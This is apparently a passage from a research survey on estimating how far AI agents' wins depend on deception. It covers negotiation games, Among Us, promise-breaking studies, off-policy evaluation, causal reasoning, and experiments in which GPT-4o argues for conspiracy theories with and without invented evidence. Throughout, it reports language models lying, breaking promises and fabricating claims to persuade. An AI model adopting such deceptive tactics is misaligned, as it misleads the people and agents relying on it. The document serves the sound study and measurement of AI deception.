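Cutting off all of an agent's messages is much easier than removing only the deceptive ones, but it also removes honest coordination. The 2.49 ratio comes from Diplomacy games with binding contracts, in which six players negotiate and one is silent. If every game has one winner, the silent player wins 6.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% if all seven can negotiate. Cutting off one agent's communication therefore lowers its win rate by 8 percentage points, even though no agent can break a promise. An evaluator who took this loss as a measure of reliance on breaking promises would report 8 points when the correct figure is zero.

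Removing the whole communication channel can still give an upper limit on how much an agent's success depends on deception, because an agent limited to honest messages can always choose to send none. This holds as long as silence counts as honest and the other players don't change their behaviour.

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in a conquest game based on Risk. Four players compete for 12 territories, and each has a secret objective to control two of the map's four regions. Once per turn, a player can start a private conversation of up to eight messages, but deals are non-binding. The researchers drew the players from six language models and tested each change to an agent from the same 162 starting positions.

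Unmodified agents won 22.2% of games, and agents that couldn't negotiate won 12.3%. Negotiation, both honest and deceptive, therefore raised the win rate by about 10 percentage points. If the games are treated as independent, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the upper limit on how much the agents relied on deceptive messages could be as high as 18 points.

In other experiments, messages made much less difference. Cicero, a Diplomacy agent that Meta presented in 2022, negotiates in ordinary English. It scored more than twice the average of human participants in an online league, and news reports praised its skill at negotiation and trickery. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested how much its messages contributed by having Cicero play 180 games against copies of itself. In each game, three copies could send messages and four were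 silent. The messages varied by game: ordinary English, only messages about game actions, or random messages from earlier games.

Cicero did best when it sent messages about game actions, but it gained only 0.2 more supply centres than with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Supply centres are the territories that count towards winning. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. The content of Cicero's messages therefore mattered little in these games, so any deception in them can't have helped much.

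Communication helped the agents that made binding contracts far more than it helped Cicero, probably because a contract restricted what both sides did next, while Cicero could ignore what it was told. When one copy of Cicero suggested a move that another copy wasn't already planning, the second copy adopted it only 7.0% of the time. Cicero persuaded humans 10.9% of the time, so its messages may help it more against people.

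Even a clear drop in performance after removing a channel doesn't prove that the agents were using it to communicate. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) repeats this warning from *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019). Adding a channel to a neural network gives it extra capacity, which may help it learn even if no other agent uses the messages. A network without the channel may do worse simply because it is smaller.

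Lowe and colleagues recommend looking for two signs of communication. Positive signalling means an agent's messages are related to what it observes or intends to do. Positive listening means another agent behaves differently because of a message. To test for listening, an evaluator can send a blank message in place of the real one and check whether the receiver's behaviour changes. The random messages in the Cicero experiment serve a similar purpose, because they remove the content of a conversation while keeping its form.

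The same problem could affect language models. A model may work out its own plan while writing a message to another player. If the evaluator removes that turn, the model may play worse because it has lost the chance to reason. The evaluator could avoid this by letting the model write the message but not delivering it.

### Giving agents permission to lie

An evaluator can test the effect of permission to deceive by adding just one sentence to an agent's instructions. *Evolving Deception* compares agents that had explicit permission with agents whose instructions didn't mention deception. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents compete for a contract, and each has private information about its own abilities and costs. A client agent chooses between them based on their public statements, and an auditor that can see the private information counts the deceptive claims. The table shows averages over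 six models for single bids and over seven pairings of models for longer exchanges.

| | Single bid, deception not mentioned | Single bid, deception allowed | Exchange, deception not mentioned | Exchange, deception allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a lie | 88% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
| Deceptive claims per session | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Win rate | 6% | 7% | 36% | 29% |

When permitted to lie, the agents lied more but did not consistently win more. For single bids, the win rate differed by less than one contract in 50. In the longer exchanges, permission lowered the win rate in six pairings and left it unchanged in the seventh. Both bidders apparently had permission, so extra lies from one side may have offset extra lies from the other.

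These figures don't measure how well the agents would have done without lying, because even the agents without permission to lie did so in most sessions. The van seller example shows how misleading the comparison can be, since the seller's best success rate rises steeply with the first few customers it may deceive and more slowly after that.

| Customers deceived | Best success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
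| 84% | 84% |
| 94% | 86.5% |

Suppose the seller deceives 84% of its customers without being asked, and 94% once it has permission. Permission raises its success rate by 2.5 points, but removing its deceptive moves would lower that rate by 34 points. An evaluator who used the effect of permission to estimate the effect of removal would wrongly conclude that the seller's success depends little on deception.

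Permission to lie also leaves the action space unchanged, so it tests the agent's willingness to lie. A model may take permission as a hint that it should lie, and add lies that don't help. *Evolving Deception* similarly suggests that the extra falsehoods occur because untrained agents mistake a large number of fabrications for persuasiveness.

Lying without permission is common in other games too. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested whether models keep public promises. The prompt gives the model its own announcement and those of the other players, then asks for its actual move. It tells the model to maximise its outcome but doesn't mention lying. On one of the study's measures, average lying rates ranged from 54% for DeepSeek-v3.2 to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

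*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of 20 agents, all run by GPT-5-mini, that shared a limited natural resource and could attack their neighbours. Each agent could declare whom it planned to attack next. When agents were without permission to lie, 44% of declarations didn't match what the agent did on the following turn, compared with 65% when they had permission.

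| Type of lie | What the agent declared | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | An attack | Attacked nobody |
| Diversion | An attack on one player | Attacked another |
| Backstab | No attack | Attacked |

Most of the increase came from diversions, which rose from 17% to 34% of declarations. Backstabs never exceeded about 2%. Some of these mismatches may not have been lies, since an agent can declare an attack sincerely and then change its mind.

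Groups that were allowed to lie did better on average. When agents had no record of how truthful each neighbour had been, 40% survived in groups that were allowed to lie, compared with 26% in groups that were not. When they had such a record, the figures were 47% and 32%. Every agent in a group had the same permission, so these results describe how the group fared, not what an individual gained by lying. An agent might gain nothing from its own false threats and still benefit if false threats made everyone more cautious.

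The researchers also removed the declarations entirely. Without them, the shared resource ran out in 40% of runs, up from 7%, but 65% of agents survived, up from 35%. Removing communication can therefore look harmful or helpful depending on the measure of success.

### Encouraging and rewarding deception

Encouraging agents to be honest did not stop them from lying in *Evolving Deception*, as with the honesty instructions in the MACHIAVELLI games. Agents could review a session and rewrite their own strategy, and some were guided to prefer truthful strategies. Gemini won every contract after revising with this guidance, but the auditor still counted 5.3 to 5.4 deceptive claims per session from Gemini and Kimi, compared with about 3.7 for agents that revised without guidance. Because the guided agents still lied, these results can't show what honest bidding would have earned.

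Revision also raised win rates sharply when the instructions didn't mention deception. Qwen's win rate rose from 8% to 44%, while the share of its sessions containing a lie rose only from 88% to 94%. Lying in more sessions can't account for most of that improvement. Qwen may have learned to tell better lies or to write better bids in general.

In the conquest game, O'Neill and colleagues prompted some agents to use deception when necessary to convince opponents that actions that helped the agent were also in the opponents' interest. They used separate prompts to advise other agents to make ambitious proposals, ask opponents for troops, or stay with a single negotiating partner.

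| Agent | Negotiations with deception | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 21.1% | 22.2% |
| Advised to deceive | 83.0% | 32.7% |
| Advised to bargain aggressively | 30.3% | 30.9% |
| Advised to seek troops | 22.9% | 30.9% |
| Advised to keep one partner | 7.4% | 16.7% |
| Unable to negotiate | None | 12.3% |

Advising agents to deceive raised their win rate by 10.5 points, but advising them to seek troops raised it by 8.7 points with hardly any more deception. The gap is about three games out of 162. Agents may have benefited mainly from having a clear bargaining strategy. The deception prompt also told them to appeal to their opponents' interests, which an honest negotiator can do.

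Agents with a single partner deceived less and won less. The prompt also kept them from dealing with other players, so the drop in wins can't be attributed to honesty, and with this number of games it could have been luck. To measure how much the unmodified agents relied on deception, the researchers would have needed agents that could negotiate freely but not deceive.

In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) trained agents to play a game in which four blue players try to rescue a general, one red player tries to find and kill the general, and a green player harvests wood. Blue players don't know anyone else's role, and players communicate only by moving and shooting. During training, some red agents earned a reward bonus for actions that would mislead others about their role.

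The bonus made the red agents much better at hiding. Blue players assigned an average probability of 0.617 to other players' true roles when they trained against these agents, compared with 0.707 against ordinary ones. Guessing from the number of players in each role would have given 0.659, so the blue players did worse than if they had observed nothing.

The red agents' score rose only from −8.71 to −7.21, on a scale from −10 to 10. If every game had ended in a win or a loss, they would have won about 14% of games instead of 6%. Fooling others about a role therefore did not lead to many more wins.

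The ordinary red agents didn't learn to deceive on their own, even though they had the same moves available. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception was less useful than they expected, or that effective deception was hard to learn. If it was hard to learn, removing deceptive moves from the ordinary agents would not have reduced their success, even if a better-trained agent could have benefited from those moves.

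### Correlations between deception and winning

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) analysed 1,100 games of Among Us between agents run by Llama 3.2, with four to eight players per game, without changing how the agents deceived. A classifier labelled 91.2% of deceptive statements as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language that misleads, 2.2% as false statements, and 0.7% as concealment. It could not classify the rest.

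None of the three types predicted who won. Equivocation became more common as players voted more people out, with a correlation of 0.56, but its odds ratio for winning was 1.00, meaning no association.

This doesn't show that deception was useless. Impostors may equivocate most when others suspect them, and suspected impostors are more likely to lose. Equivocation could then save some impostors who would otherwise be voted out, even though it appears mostly in difficult games. An analyst would have to correct for each game's difficulty, which the next section discusses.

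The classification is also uncertain. Milkowski and Weninger compared the types of deception in impostors' and crewmates' speech, although crewmates have no role to hide. Some of the speech classified as equivocation was therefore probably just vague.

The human games in Wongkamjan and colleagues' study show a similar problem. Cicero won 20 of 24 games against groups that included two to four humans. The researchers' software flagged a broken commitment in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to humans, compared with 1.2% of humans' messages to Cicero and 1.5% of humans' messages to each other. Only about half of the flagged cases were actual broken commitments. Cicero won most often and had the lowest rate of flagged messages, but it was also much better at tactics, so honesty may not have been why it won.

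The correlations in Among Us seem to conflict with the steering experiment, in which making impostors more honest eliminated most of their wins. The two studies used different models, which may explain some of the difference. But a correlation can only show the effect of something that varies between games, and impostors normally hide their role in every game. The data therefore contain no openly honest impostors for comparison. Impostors might depend completely on hiding their role, and counting their evasive remarks would not show this.

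## Estimating the honest outcome from logs and replays

An evaluator can't always run a restricted agent from the start. The runs may cost too much, or the original opponents may have been people who won't play again. The evaluator can still estimate what the agent would have achieved honestly from records of past games, or from a simulation that can restart partway through. Researchers call this counterfactual or off-policy evaluation, which estimates how an agent would have done under a policy other than the one it followed.

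### Reweighting the logs

Suppose an agent plays 1,000 games, half of them easy and half hard. In easy games it lies 20% of the time and wins 90% of the time whether or not it lies. In hard games it lies 80% of the time, and it wins 50% of the time when it lies and 30% when it doesn't.

| | Games with a lie | Won | Games without a lie | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 360 (90%) |
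| Hard | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 390 (78%) |

The bottom row makes lying look harmful, although lying doesn't lower the win rate in either kind of game. Difficulty confounds the comparison because the agent lies mostly in hard games, which it often loses anyway. The Among Us correlations in the previous section may have the same flaw.

Importance weighting corrects for this by giving more weight to honest games that the agent was unlikely to play honestly:

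**weight = probability of the move under the honest policy / probability under the agent's own policy**

**honest win rate = sum of the weights of the games won / number of games**

Games with a lie get a weight of 0, because an honest policy would never produce them. An honest easy game gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and an honest hard game gets 1/0.2 = 5, so the 100 honest hard games represent all 500 hard games.

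**(360 × 1.25 + 30 × 5) / 1,000 = 60%**

The agent actually won 68% of its games, so its reliance on deception is 8 percentage points. The margin of error is about 4 points either way, mostly because there are few honest hard games.

The agent gained these 8 points from the lies it told. It could have gained more by lying in every hard game, which would have raised its win rate to 70%. Weighting can't reveal better honest moves that the agent never tried.

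### Where weighting fails

If the agent had lied in 99% of hard games, the log would contain about five honest hard games, each with a weight of 100. One more win among those five would raise the estimate by 10 points, which is more than the whole effect.

If the agent had lied in every hard game, the log would contain no honest hard games to weight. Its honest win rate in hard games could be anything from 0% to 100%, so its overall honest win rate could be anything from 45% to 95%. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) narrows such ranges by assuming that results change smoothly between similar situations. For example, suppose honest play wins 40% of moderately hard games, and the evaluator assumes that the rate differs by at most 15 percentage points in slightly harder ones. Honest play would then win between 25% and 55% of the harder games. The evaluator can't check this assumption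 against the log, because the agent never played the harder games honestly.

When games are long, the logs contain few completely honest games, even if the agent is often honest. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard formula, which multiplies the weights of all the decisions in a game. An agent that chooses honestly half the time at each of ten decisions plays a completely honest game once in 1,024 games on average, and that game gets a weight of 1,024.

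Weighting also fails if the log omits something that influenced both the agent's choice and the result. If the log didn't record difficulty, the evaluator would see only that the agent lied in half its games. Every honest game would get a weight of 2, the estimated honest win rate would be 78%, and lying would seem to have lowered the agent's win rate by 10 percentage points. The method assumes that the agent's choice depended only on the recorded context and unrelated chance, as *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) explains.

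Namkoong and colleagues use sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to illustrate the problem. Undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and the antibiotics, and it also affects the patient's survival, but it may not appear in the hospital's records. If hidden factors influence every decision, the bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. For example, if each weight is 10% too high, the product of 20 weights is 6.7 times its correct value. When a hidden factor affects only one decision, Namkoong and colleagues can calculate useful worst-case limits.

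Evaluators of AI agents have an advantage over hospital researchers, because a language model's choice depends only on its input and on random sampling. An evaluator who saved the complete input can give it to the same model many times and measure how often it lies. The evaluator can then use that frequency to calculate the weight, even if nobody has labelled the game as easy or hard. This method doesn't help if the model always lies at that point.

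Most analyses of game logs can't replay the games without the deceptive moves, because the players were human. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) labelled eight tactics in players' messages, including reasoning, compliments and apologies. All eight correlated with gaining territory, with coefficients between 0.13 and 0.24. But players who already hold more territory have more opportunities to negotiate, so the researchers also compared winners and losers who held the same number of supply centres. Winners still used more tactics. This comparison removes one confounder, but winners may also plan better, and better planning may produce both the messages and the wins. The correlations between persuasion strategies and belief change in the next section need the same caution.

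### Replaying from the moment before a lie

In a replay, the evaluator returns to the moment before a deceptive move, substitutes an honest one, runs the rest of the simulation many times and averages the results. For the false $1.00 soda quote in Vending-Bench, an evaluator with a saved copy of the simulation could restore the state just before the email was sent, replace the email with one that asks for a discount without inventing a price, and run the rest of the year 50 times. The evaluator would also need to run it 50 times with the original email, because the recorded year is only one of many possible outcomes.

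The result depends on which honest move replaces the deceptive one. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) makes the same point about a woman who takes two aspirins for a headache. If she had not taken two, she might have taken none, taken three, or gone to bed with a wet towel around her head. For the soda email, asking politely, revealing the true price of $1.35 and sending nothing could all lead to different balances. To measure reliance on deception, an evaluator should let the agent look for the best honest email.

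The evaluator must also decide whether to let the agent lie later in the replay. If so, the agent could put the false quote in its next email, and the replay would measure only the value of lying now rather than a day later. Masking deceptive moves until the end of the replay measures the value of all deception from the first masked move onward.

Lies told before the replay starts can distort the result in either direction. Suppose an agent wins 70% of games when it can lie and 60% when it is honest from the start, so its reliance on deception is 10 percentage points. On turn 3 it gains an ally with a false promise, and the evaluator replays the game from turn 8.

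- **The earlier lie needs upkeep.** On turn 8, the ally asks whether the promise still stands. An honest answer exposes the lie, the ally attacks, and the agent wins only 40% of the replays. The replay shows a loss of 30 points, but an agent that had been honest throughout would have had nothing to confess.
- **The earlier lie has already paid off.** The false promise has won the agent a territory that it will keep whatever it says next. Honest play from turn 8 wins 68% of the time, so the replay shows a loss of only 2 points.

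To avoid both errors, the evaluator can return to the point before the first deceptive move and mask deceptive moves from there on. This saves little if the agent lies in its opening message, because the replay is then a restricted run from the start. The average should also include games in which the agent never lied, with a loss of zero. A replay from turn 8 is still the right way to measure what a particular lie was worth, given everything that came before it.

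If the agent keeps notes, they can distort a replay even when the game is restored. If the notes already contain a plan to quote $1.00, an agent that has just sent an honest email may follow that plan and negotiate badly. Deleting the plan fixes this, but the replay then changes more than one move.

### Counterfactual values in Diplomacy

Human opponents can't forget a conversation and have it again, so an evaluator may have to estimate how the game would have continued. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang et al., 2025) uses such estimates to detect deceptive offers in Diplomacy. The researchers' program translates a message into the moves the sender requests and promises. It then uses the value function of Cicero, the Diplomacy agent from the previous section, to estimate each player's future success under moves nobody has played. The researchers call this counterfactual reinforcement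 learning.

Suppose Austria asks Italy for support and promises a move in return, but has another plan. The values below are invented.

| Italy's move | Austria's move | Value to Italy | Value to Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own plan | As promised | 20 | 24 |
| As requested | As promised | 26 | 27 |
| As requested | Its other plan | 12 | 30 |
| Its own plan | Its other plan | 18 | 22 |

The method calculates three quantities:

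- **Bait** is what Italy gains by agreeing if Austria keeps its word: 26 − 20 = 6.
- **Switch** is what Italy loses if it agrees and Austria betrays it: 26 − 12 = 14.
- **Edge** is what Austria gains from Italy's agreement when Austria follows its other plan: 30 − 22 = 8.

A classifier combines these numbers with the text of the message. On 1,000 messages from human games, 80 of which were lies according to their senders, the classifier caught 19 of the lies and raised one false alarm. A language model that judged the messages directly caught 55% of the lies but flagged nearly half of all messages. On a larger set of games involving humans and Cicero, 73% of the classifier's flags were correct.

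Austria could have made the same offer honestly and kept its promise, for a value of 27. Betraying Italy adds only 3, and the value of the lie is this difference rather than the edge. An evaluator could calculate it with the same value function, but the result would be only as accurate as Cicero's estimates.

A strong incentive to lie doesn't prove that someone lied. In the one false alarm, Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia but kept its promise.

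A detection rate as low as the classifier's would also distort the weighted estimate. Of the 61 lies the classifier missed, 41 contained no explicit proposal that the program could extract. Suppose an evaluator used a detector with the same detection rate and no false alarms to label the 1,000 games in the earlier example. About 305 of the 400 hard games with a lie would count as honest. The estimated honest win rate would rise to 67.5%, and reliance would shrink from 8 points to half a point.

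### Sorting broken promises by payoff

When a game's payoffs are known exactly, the evaluator doesn't need a value function to calculate what a broken promise earns. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* does this calculation for nine language models in six simple games. It defines the incentive to deceive as the best payoff the agent could get from any move, minus its payoff from keeping its promise, assuming everyone else keeps theirs. The models broke their promises in 56.6% of cases on average. The study sorts the broken promises into four classes by their effect on the agent and the group, and reports how often models chose each class when it was available.

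| Class | Agent's payoff | Group's welfare | Chosen when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Doesn't fall | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Falls | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Doesn't rise | Rises | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Doesn't rise | Doesn't rise | 19.3% |

Only win-win and selfish deviations can add to an agent's reliance on deception. Forcing the agent to keep its promise in the other two classes would leave its payoff unchanged or raise it. The overall deviation rate of 56.6% therefore includes mistakes and sacrifices as well as profitable deviations.

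Even a profitable deviation may not depend on deception. In one game, three players each have five tokens and may put some into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. Each token an agent contributes returns only half a token to it. An agent that promised five tokens but contributes none gains 2.5 tokens compared with keeping its promise, and each of the others loses 2.5. This selfish deviation therefore has an incentive of 2.5. But the calculation holds the other players' moves fixed, so the agent would earn just as much if it announced truthfully that it would contribute nothing. Its reliance on the false promise is zero. The promise would have value only if it persuaded others to contribute more.

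For most models, the written reasoning behind most deviations showed little or no sign that the model knew it was breaking a promise. The models also didn't choose their promises, so the deviations are weak evidence that the models were trying to create a false belief.

### Measuring the effect on the listener

Other researchers measure deception by what happens to the person who hears it. Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, compare the listener's result after a conversation with the result they would have had by acting on their earlier beliefs:

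**regret = listener's reward without the conversation − listener's reward with it**

A speaker is deceptive if the regret is positive and altruistic if it is negative. The reward can represent practical outcomes, such as whether a buyer visits a suitable house, or the accuracy of the listener's beliefs. Regret covers omissions and statements that are true but misleading, which a count of false statements would miss.

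Fifty people rated how deceptive a speaker was in conversations about a house, conversations about nutrition, and small talk. A measure combining beliefs and practical outcomes correlated with their ratings at 0.70 for the house, 0.37 for nutrition and 0.48 for small talk. GPT-4's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.19 at most.

Regret measures the listener's loss rather than the speaker's gain, so it doesn't show how much the speaker relies on deception. A seller may waste a buyer's afternoon by lying about a garage and still sell nothing. Regret also compares the listener's outcome with what would have happened if the speaker had stayed silent, rather than if the speaker had been honest. Suppose a seller truthfully mentions a new roof but lies about the garage. The buyer ends up $2,000 better off than with no conversation, but would have been $5,000 better off with an honest one. The formula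 would classify this seller as altruistic. It also ignores intention, so an honest mistake that harms the listener counts as deception.

A later study, *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), measured how much further from the truth a listener's beliefs were after a conversation than before it. This measure, called belief misalignment, correlated at 0.788 with human ratings, compared with 0.738 for a version of regret that counted any change in belief, even one towards the truth.

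They also used belief misalignment to train a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to mislead buyers less when persuading them to view a house.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained to minimise misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The fine-tuned model misled buyers much less and its average reward did not fall, so much of the original deception may not have increased the reward. The loss of 0.12 in the last row probably overstates how much the remaining deception increased it, because the training for that row rewarded the model only for leaving buyers' beliefs accurate, not for persuading them.

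### Whether a particular win needed the lie

Average reliance doesn't show whether a lie decided a particular game. Dawid and colleagues distinguish between asking whether aspirin will help a headache and asking whether it was the aspirin that cured one. A trial can answer the first question by comparing recovery rates with and without aspirin, but the second depends on what would have happened to the same person without it, which nobody can observe.

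*Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) explains that courts usually apply a "but-for" test, under which an exposure caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the exposure. By this test, a lie caused an agent's win if the agent would have lost without it.

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) shows how to put limits on the probability that an outcome passes. In the hard games from the earlier example, the agent wins 50% with a lie and 30% without, but the log doesn't show how many games it would win both ways.

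- If honesty would win 30 of the same 50 games, only 20 of the wins needed the lie, or 40%.
- If honesty would win only games that lying loses, all 50 wins needed the lie, or 100%.

The probability that a hard win depended on the lie is therefore between 40% and 100%. It is exactly 40% if a lie never turns a win into a loss. Lawyers sometimes treat a doubled risk as proof that an exposure was more likely than not the cause. Lying raises the win rate here by a factor of only 1.67, which is below that standard, but the probability could still be well over half.

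Tian and Pearl also combine logs with experiments. Suppose a restricted experiment gives an honest win rate of 60%, and the log shows an actual win rate of 68%, with 29% of all games won with a lie. Then at least 8/29 (28%) of the wins with a lie needed it. This lower limit doesn't require a record of difficulty, but having one reduces the upper limit from 100% to 72%, because lying could have been necessary in at most 10 of the 90 easy wins. If lies never backfire, 80 of the 290 wins with a lie needed it, and the agent would have won the other 210 without lying.

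Replaying a simulation with the same random numbers can show both outcomes if the chance events, such as dice rolls, happen regardless of what anyone says. But once an email changes, the supplier writes a different reply, and the old random numbers no longer correspond to the same events. Many replays give the probability of winning honestly from that position, but they can't show what would have happened in that exact game.

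### Backup plans and actual causes

The but-for test can also give a result that seems wrong. Suppose the van seller from the earlier example lies about the engine and the customer buys. If the seller had not lied, it would have made an honest pitch, which would also have persuaded this customer. The lie therefore fails the but-for test, even though it persuaded the customer.

Philosophers call this preemption. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Most people would say that Suzy's throw broke the bottle, even though Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later if she hadn't thrown.

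Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, developed a definition of actual causation for such cases. It asks whether the outcome depends on the event under suitable conditions, even if it doesn't depend on it in the situation as a whole. Halpern later simplified the definition to three requirements:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There are some other facts which, if held as they actually were, make the outcome depend on the event.
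3. No part of the proposed cause is unnecessary.

In the van example, the seller never made the honest pitch. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the lie, the customer hears neither pitch and doesn't buy, so the lie is an actual cause of the sale. The agent's reliance on deception with this customer is still zero, because it would have made the sale honestly if it hadn't lied.

The seller might also lie about the engine and show a forged inspection report, when either alone would have made the sale. The sale would still happen if only one were removed, so neither passes the but-for test by itself. Under Halpern's simplified definition, the two together are the cause and each is part of it. An evaluator measuring reliance would have to remove both, as with the substitutes discussed earlier. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), which builds on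 Halpern's definition, uses both patterns to test its method for explaining individual outcomes.

Whether a lie counts as an actual cause also depends on which events the evaluator includes in the model. Halpern and Pearl accept that two closely related models of the same situation can lead to different verdicts. If a model of the van sale records only whether the seller lied and whether the customer bought, the evaluator can't hold fixed the fact that the seller didn't make the honest pitch. The customer then buys with or without the lie, so the lie no longer counts as a cause. An evaluator who reports that a lie caused a win should therefore list the alternatives in the model and state which ones were held fixed.

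## Experiments that restrict language models to truthful persuasion

Researchers measure how much persuasion depends on false statements by comparing people who talk to a model that may say anything with people who talk to a model that must be truthful. If the groups are otherwise alike, the difference in how far their opinions move is the effect of the false statements. The restriction is usually an instruction or a penalty rather than a mask, and a model told to be truthful can respond by arguing for the other side.

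### Arguing for conspiracy theories

The most direct test is *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), which reports four studies with 3,996 American participants. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75. An AI model then argued for or against the theory in a text conversation, and the participant rated their belief again.

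The first three studies used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Study 1 used a version retrained not to refuse requests, and Studies 2 and 3 used the standard version. In Studies 1 and 2, the researchers' prompts allowed the model to invent evidence. In Study 3, they instead prompted it to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments. An automated fact-checker scored the models' claims from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims that scored below 40 as false.

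| Version of GPT-4o | Belief change, arguing for the theory | False claims | Belief change, arguing against it | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained not to refuse | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Standard, accurate arguments only | +4.55 | 5.9% | −10.98 | 4.0% |

Instructing the model to be accurate reduced its effect from 11.9 points to 4.55. The loss of 7.35 points, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points, is 62% of the original effect. The restricted model still made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, so it didn't simply say less.

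An instruction to be accurate might make a model hedge or sound less confident, which would weaken its arguments even if it had never relied on false claims. The cases where the model argued against the theories serve as a check on such side effects, because it made few false claims there to begin with and the instruction had little to remove. The model's effect in these cases fell by only 1.9 points, which could easily be chance. But the margin of error on that difference is about 3 points, so the check can't rule out a moderate side effect.

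Another weakness of the comparison between Studies 2 and 3 is that Costello and colleagues recruited participants for each study separately instead of randomly assigning them to the restricted or unrestricted model. The average age was 59 in Study 2 and 48 in Study 3. Age did not predict how easily people were persuaded, and the similar results for arguing against the theories suggest that the two groups were comparable in other ways too. The researchers preregistered the other three studies but not Study 3, and they describe all its results as exploratory.

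### When the model changes sides

Under the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to, compared with about 3% in Study 2. The researchers read 60 of these conversations under the accuracy instruction and found that the model often started presenting accurate information and then argued against the theory. Participants' belief fell by 14.4 points on average.

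These conversations pull the average down sharply. If x is the average change in the other 85.2%, then:

**0.852x + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.55**

**x = 7.84**

When the restricted model did argue for the theory, it therefore raised belief by about 7.8 points, or two-thirds of the unrestricted model's effect. Costello and colleagues put the share at 64%. The small difference probably comes from how they adjusted for participants' initial beliefs and which unrestricted conversations they included.

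The loss of 7.35 points can be split into two parts, assuming the unrestricted model would have raised belief by 11.9 points in both groups of conversations.

| Restricted model | Share of conversations | Unrestricted effect | Restricted effect | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the theory | 85.2% | +11.9 | +7.84 | 0.852 × 4.06 = 3.46 |
| Did not argue for it | 14.8% | +11.9 | −14.4 | 0.148 × 26.3 = 3.89 |
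| Total | 100% | +11.9 | +4.55 | 7.35 |

More than half the loss came from about one conversation in seven. In those conversations, the model stopped pursuing its assigned goal, so those results don't show how well it could have persuaded people honestly.

A persuader trying to succeed would never argue for the other side, because changing the subject would work better. In earlier experiments with the same design, people who talked to an AI about something unrelated hardly changed their belief in their conspiracy theory. If the restricted model had changed the subject in the 14.8% of conversations where it changed sides, its average effect would have been 0.852 × 7.84 = 6.7 points, and the loss would have been 5.2. If it had argued for the theory as successfully in those conversations as in the rest, its average effect would have been 7.8 points and the loss only 4.1. GPT-4o's reliance on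 false claims in this task is therefore probably closer to 4 or 5 points than to 7.

The lower figure may be too optimistic, because the model did not change sides at random. It presumably switched most often when few true facts supported the theory, so an honest case for those theories would have been weaker than average. This selection also affects the split in the table. The abandoned theories may have been hard to defend even with invented evidence. If the unrestricted model would have raised belief in them by only 6 points, changing sides would explain 3.0 points of the loss and weaker arguments would explain 4.3.

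To reduce this problem, Costello and colleagues estimated whether the model would have followed the opposite instruction in each conversation. They then compared only those Study 3 conversations where it would probably have argued for either side. Arguing for the theory moved belief 3.1 points less than arguing against it, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 6.1. The accuracy instruction therefore seems to have given the truth an advantage even without refusals, but the interval barely excludes zero.

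### What true statements could still do

The fact-checker rated 91% of the participants' theories as false and 2% as true. The restricted model still raised belief in them, mostly with accurate claims. Costello and colleagues attribute this to misleading truths, such as suggestive facts presented without context.

The experiment therefore measures only part of the model's reliance on fabrication, because 5.9% of the restricted model's claims were still false. Its reliance on deception of all kinds could be much greater. If the model believes a theory is false, any attempt to convince someone of it is deceptive, even if each sentence is accurate. A fully honest model would have to explain that the theory is probably wrong, much as an honest impostor in Among Us might have to confess. On that view, all 11.9 points depended on deception, and the instruction only changed which kind the model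 used.

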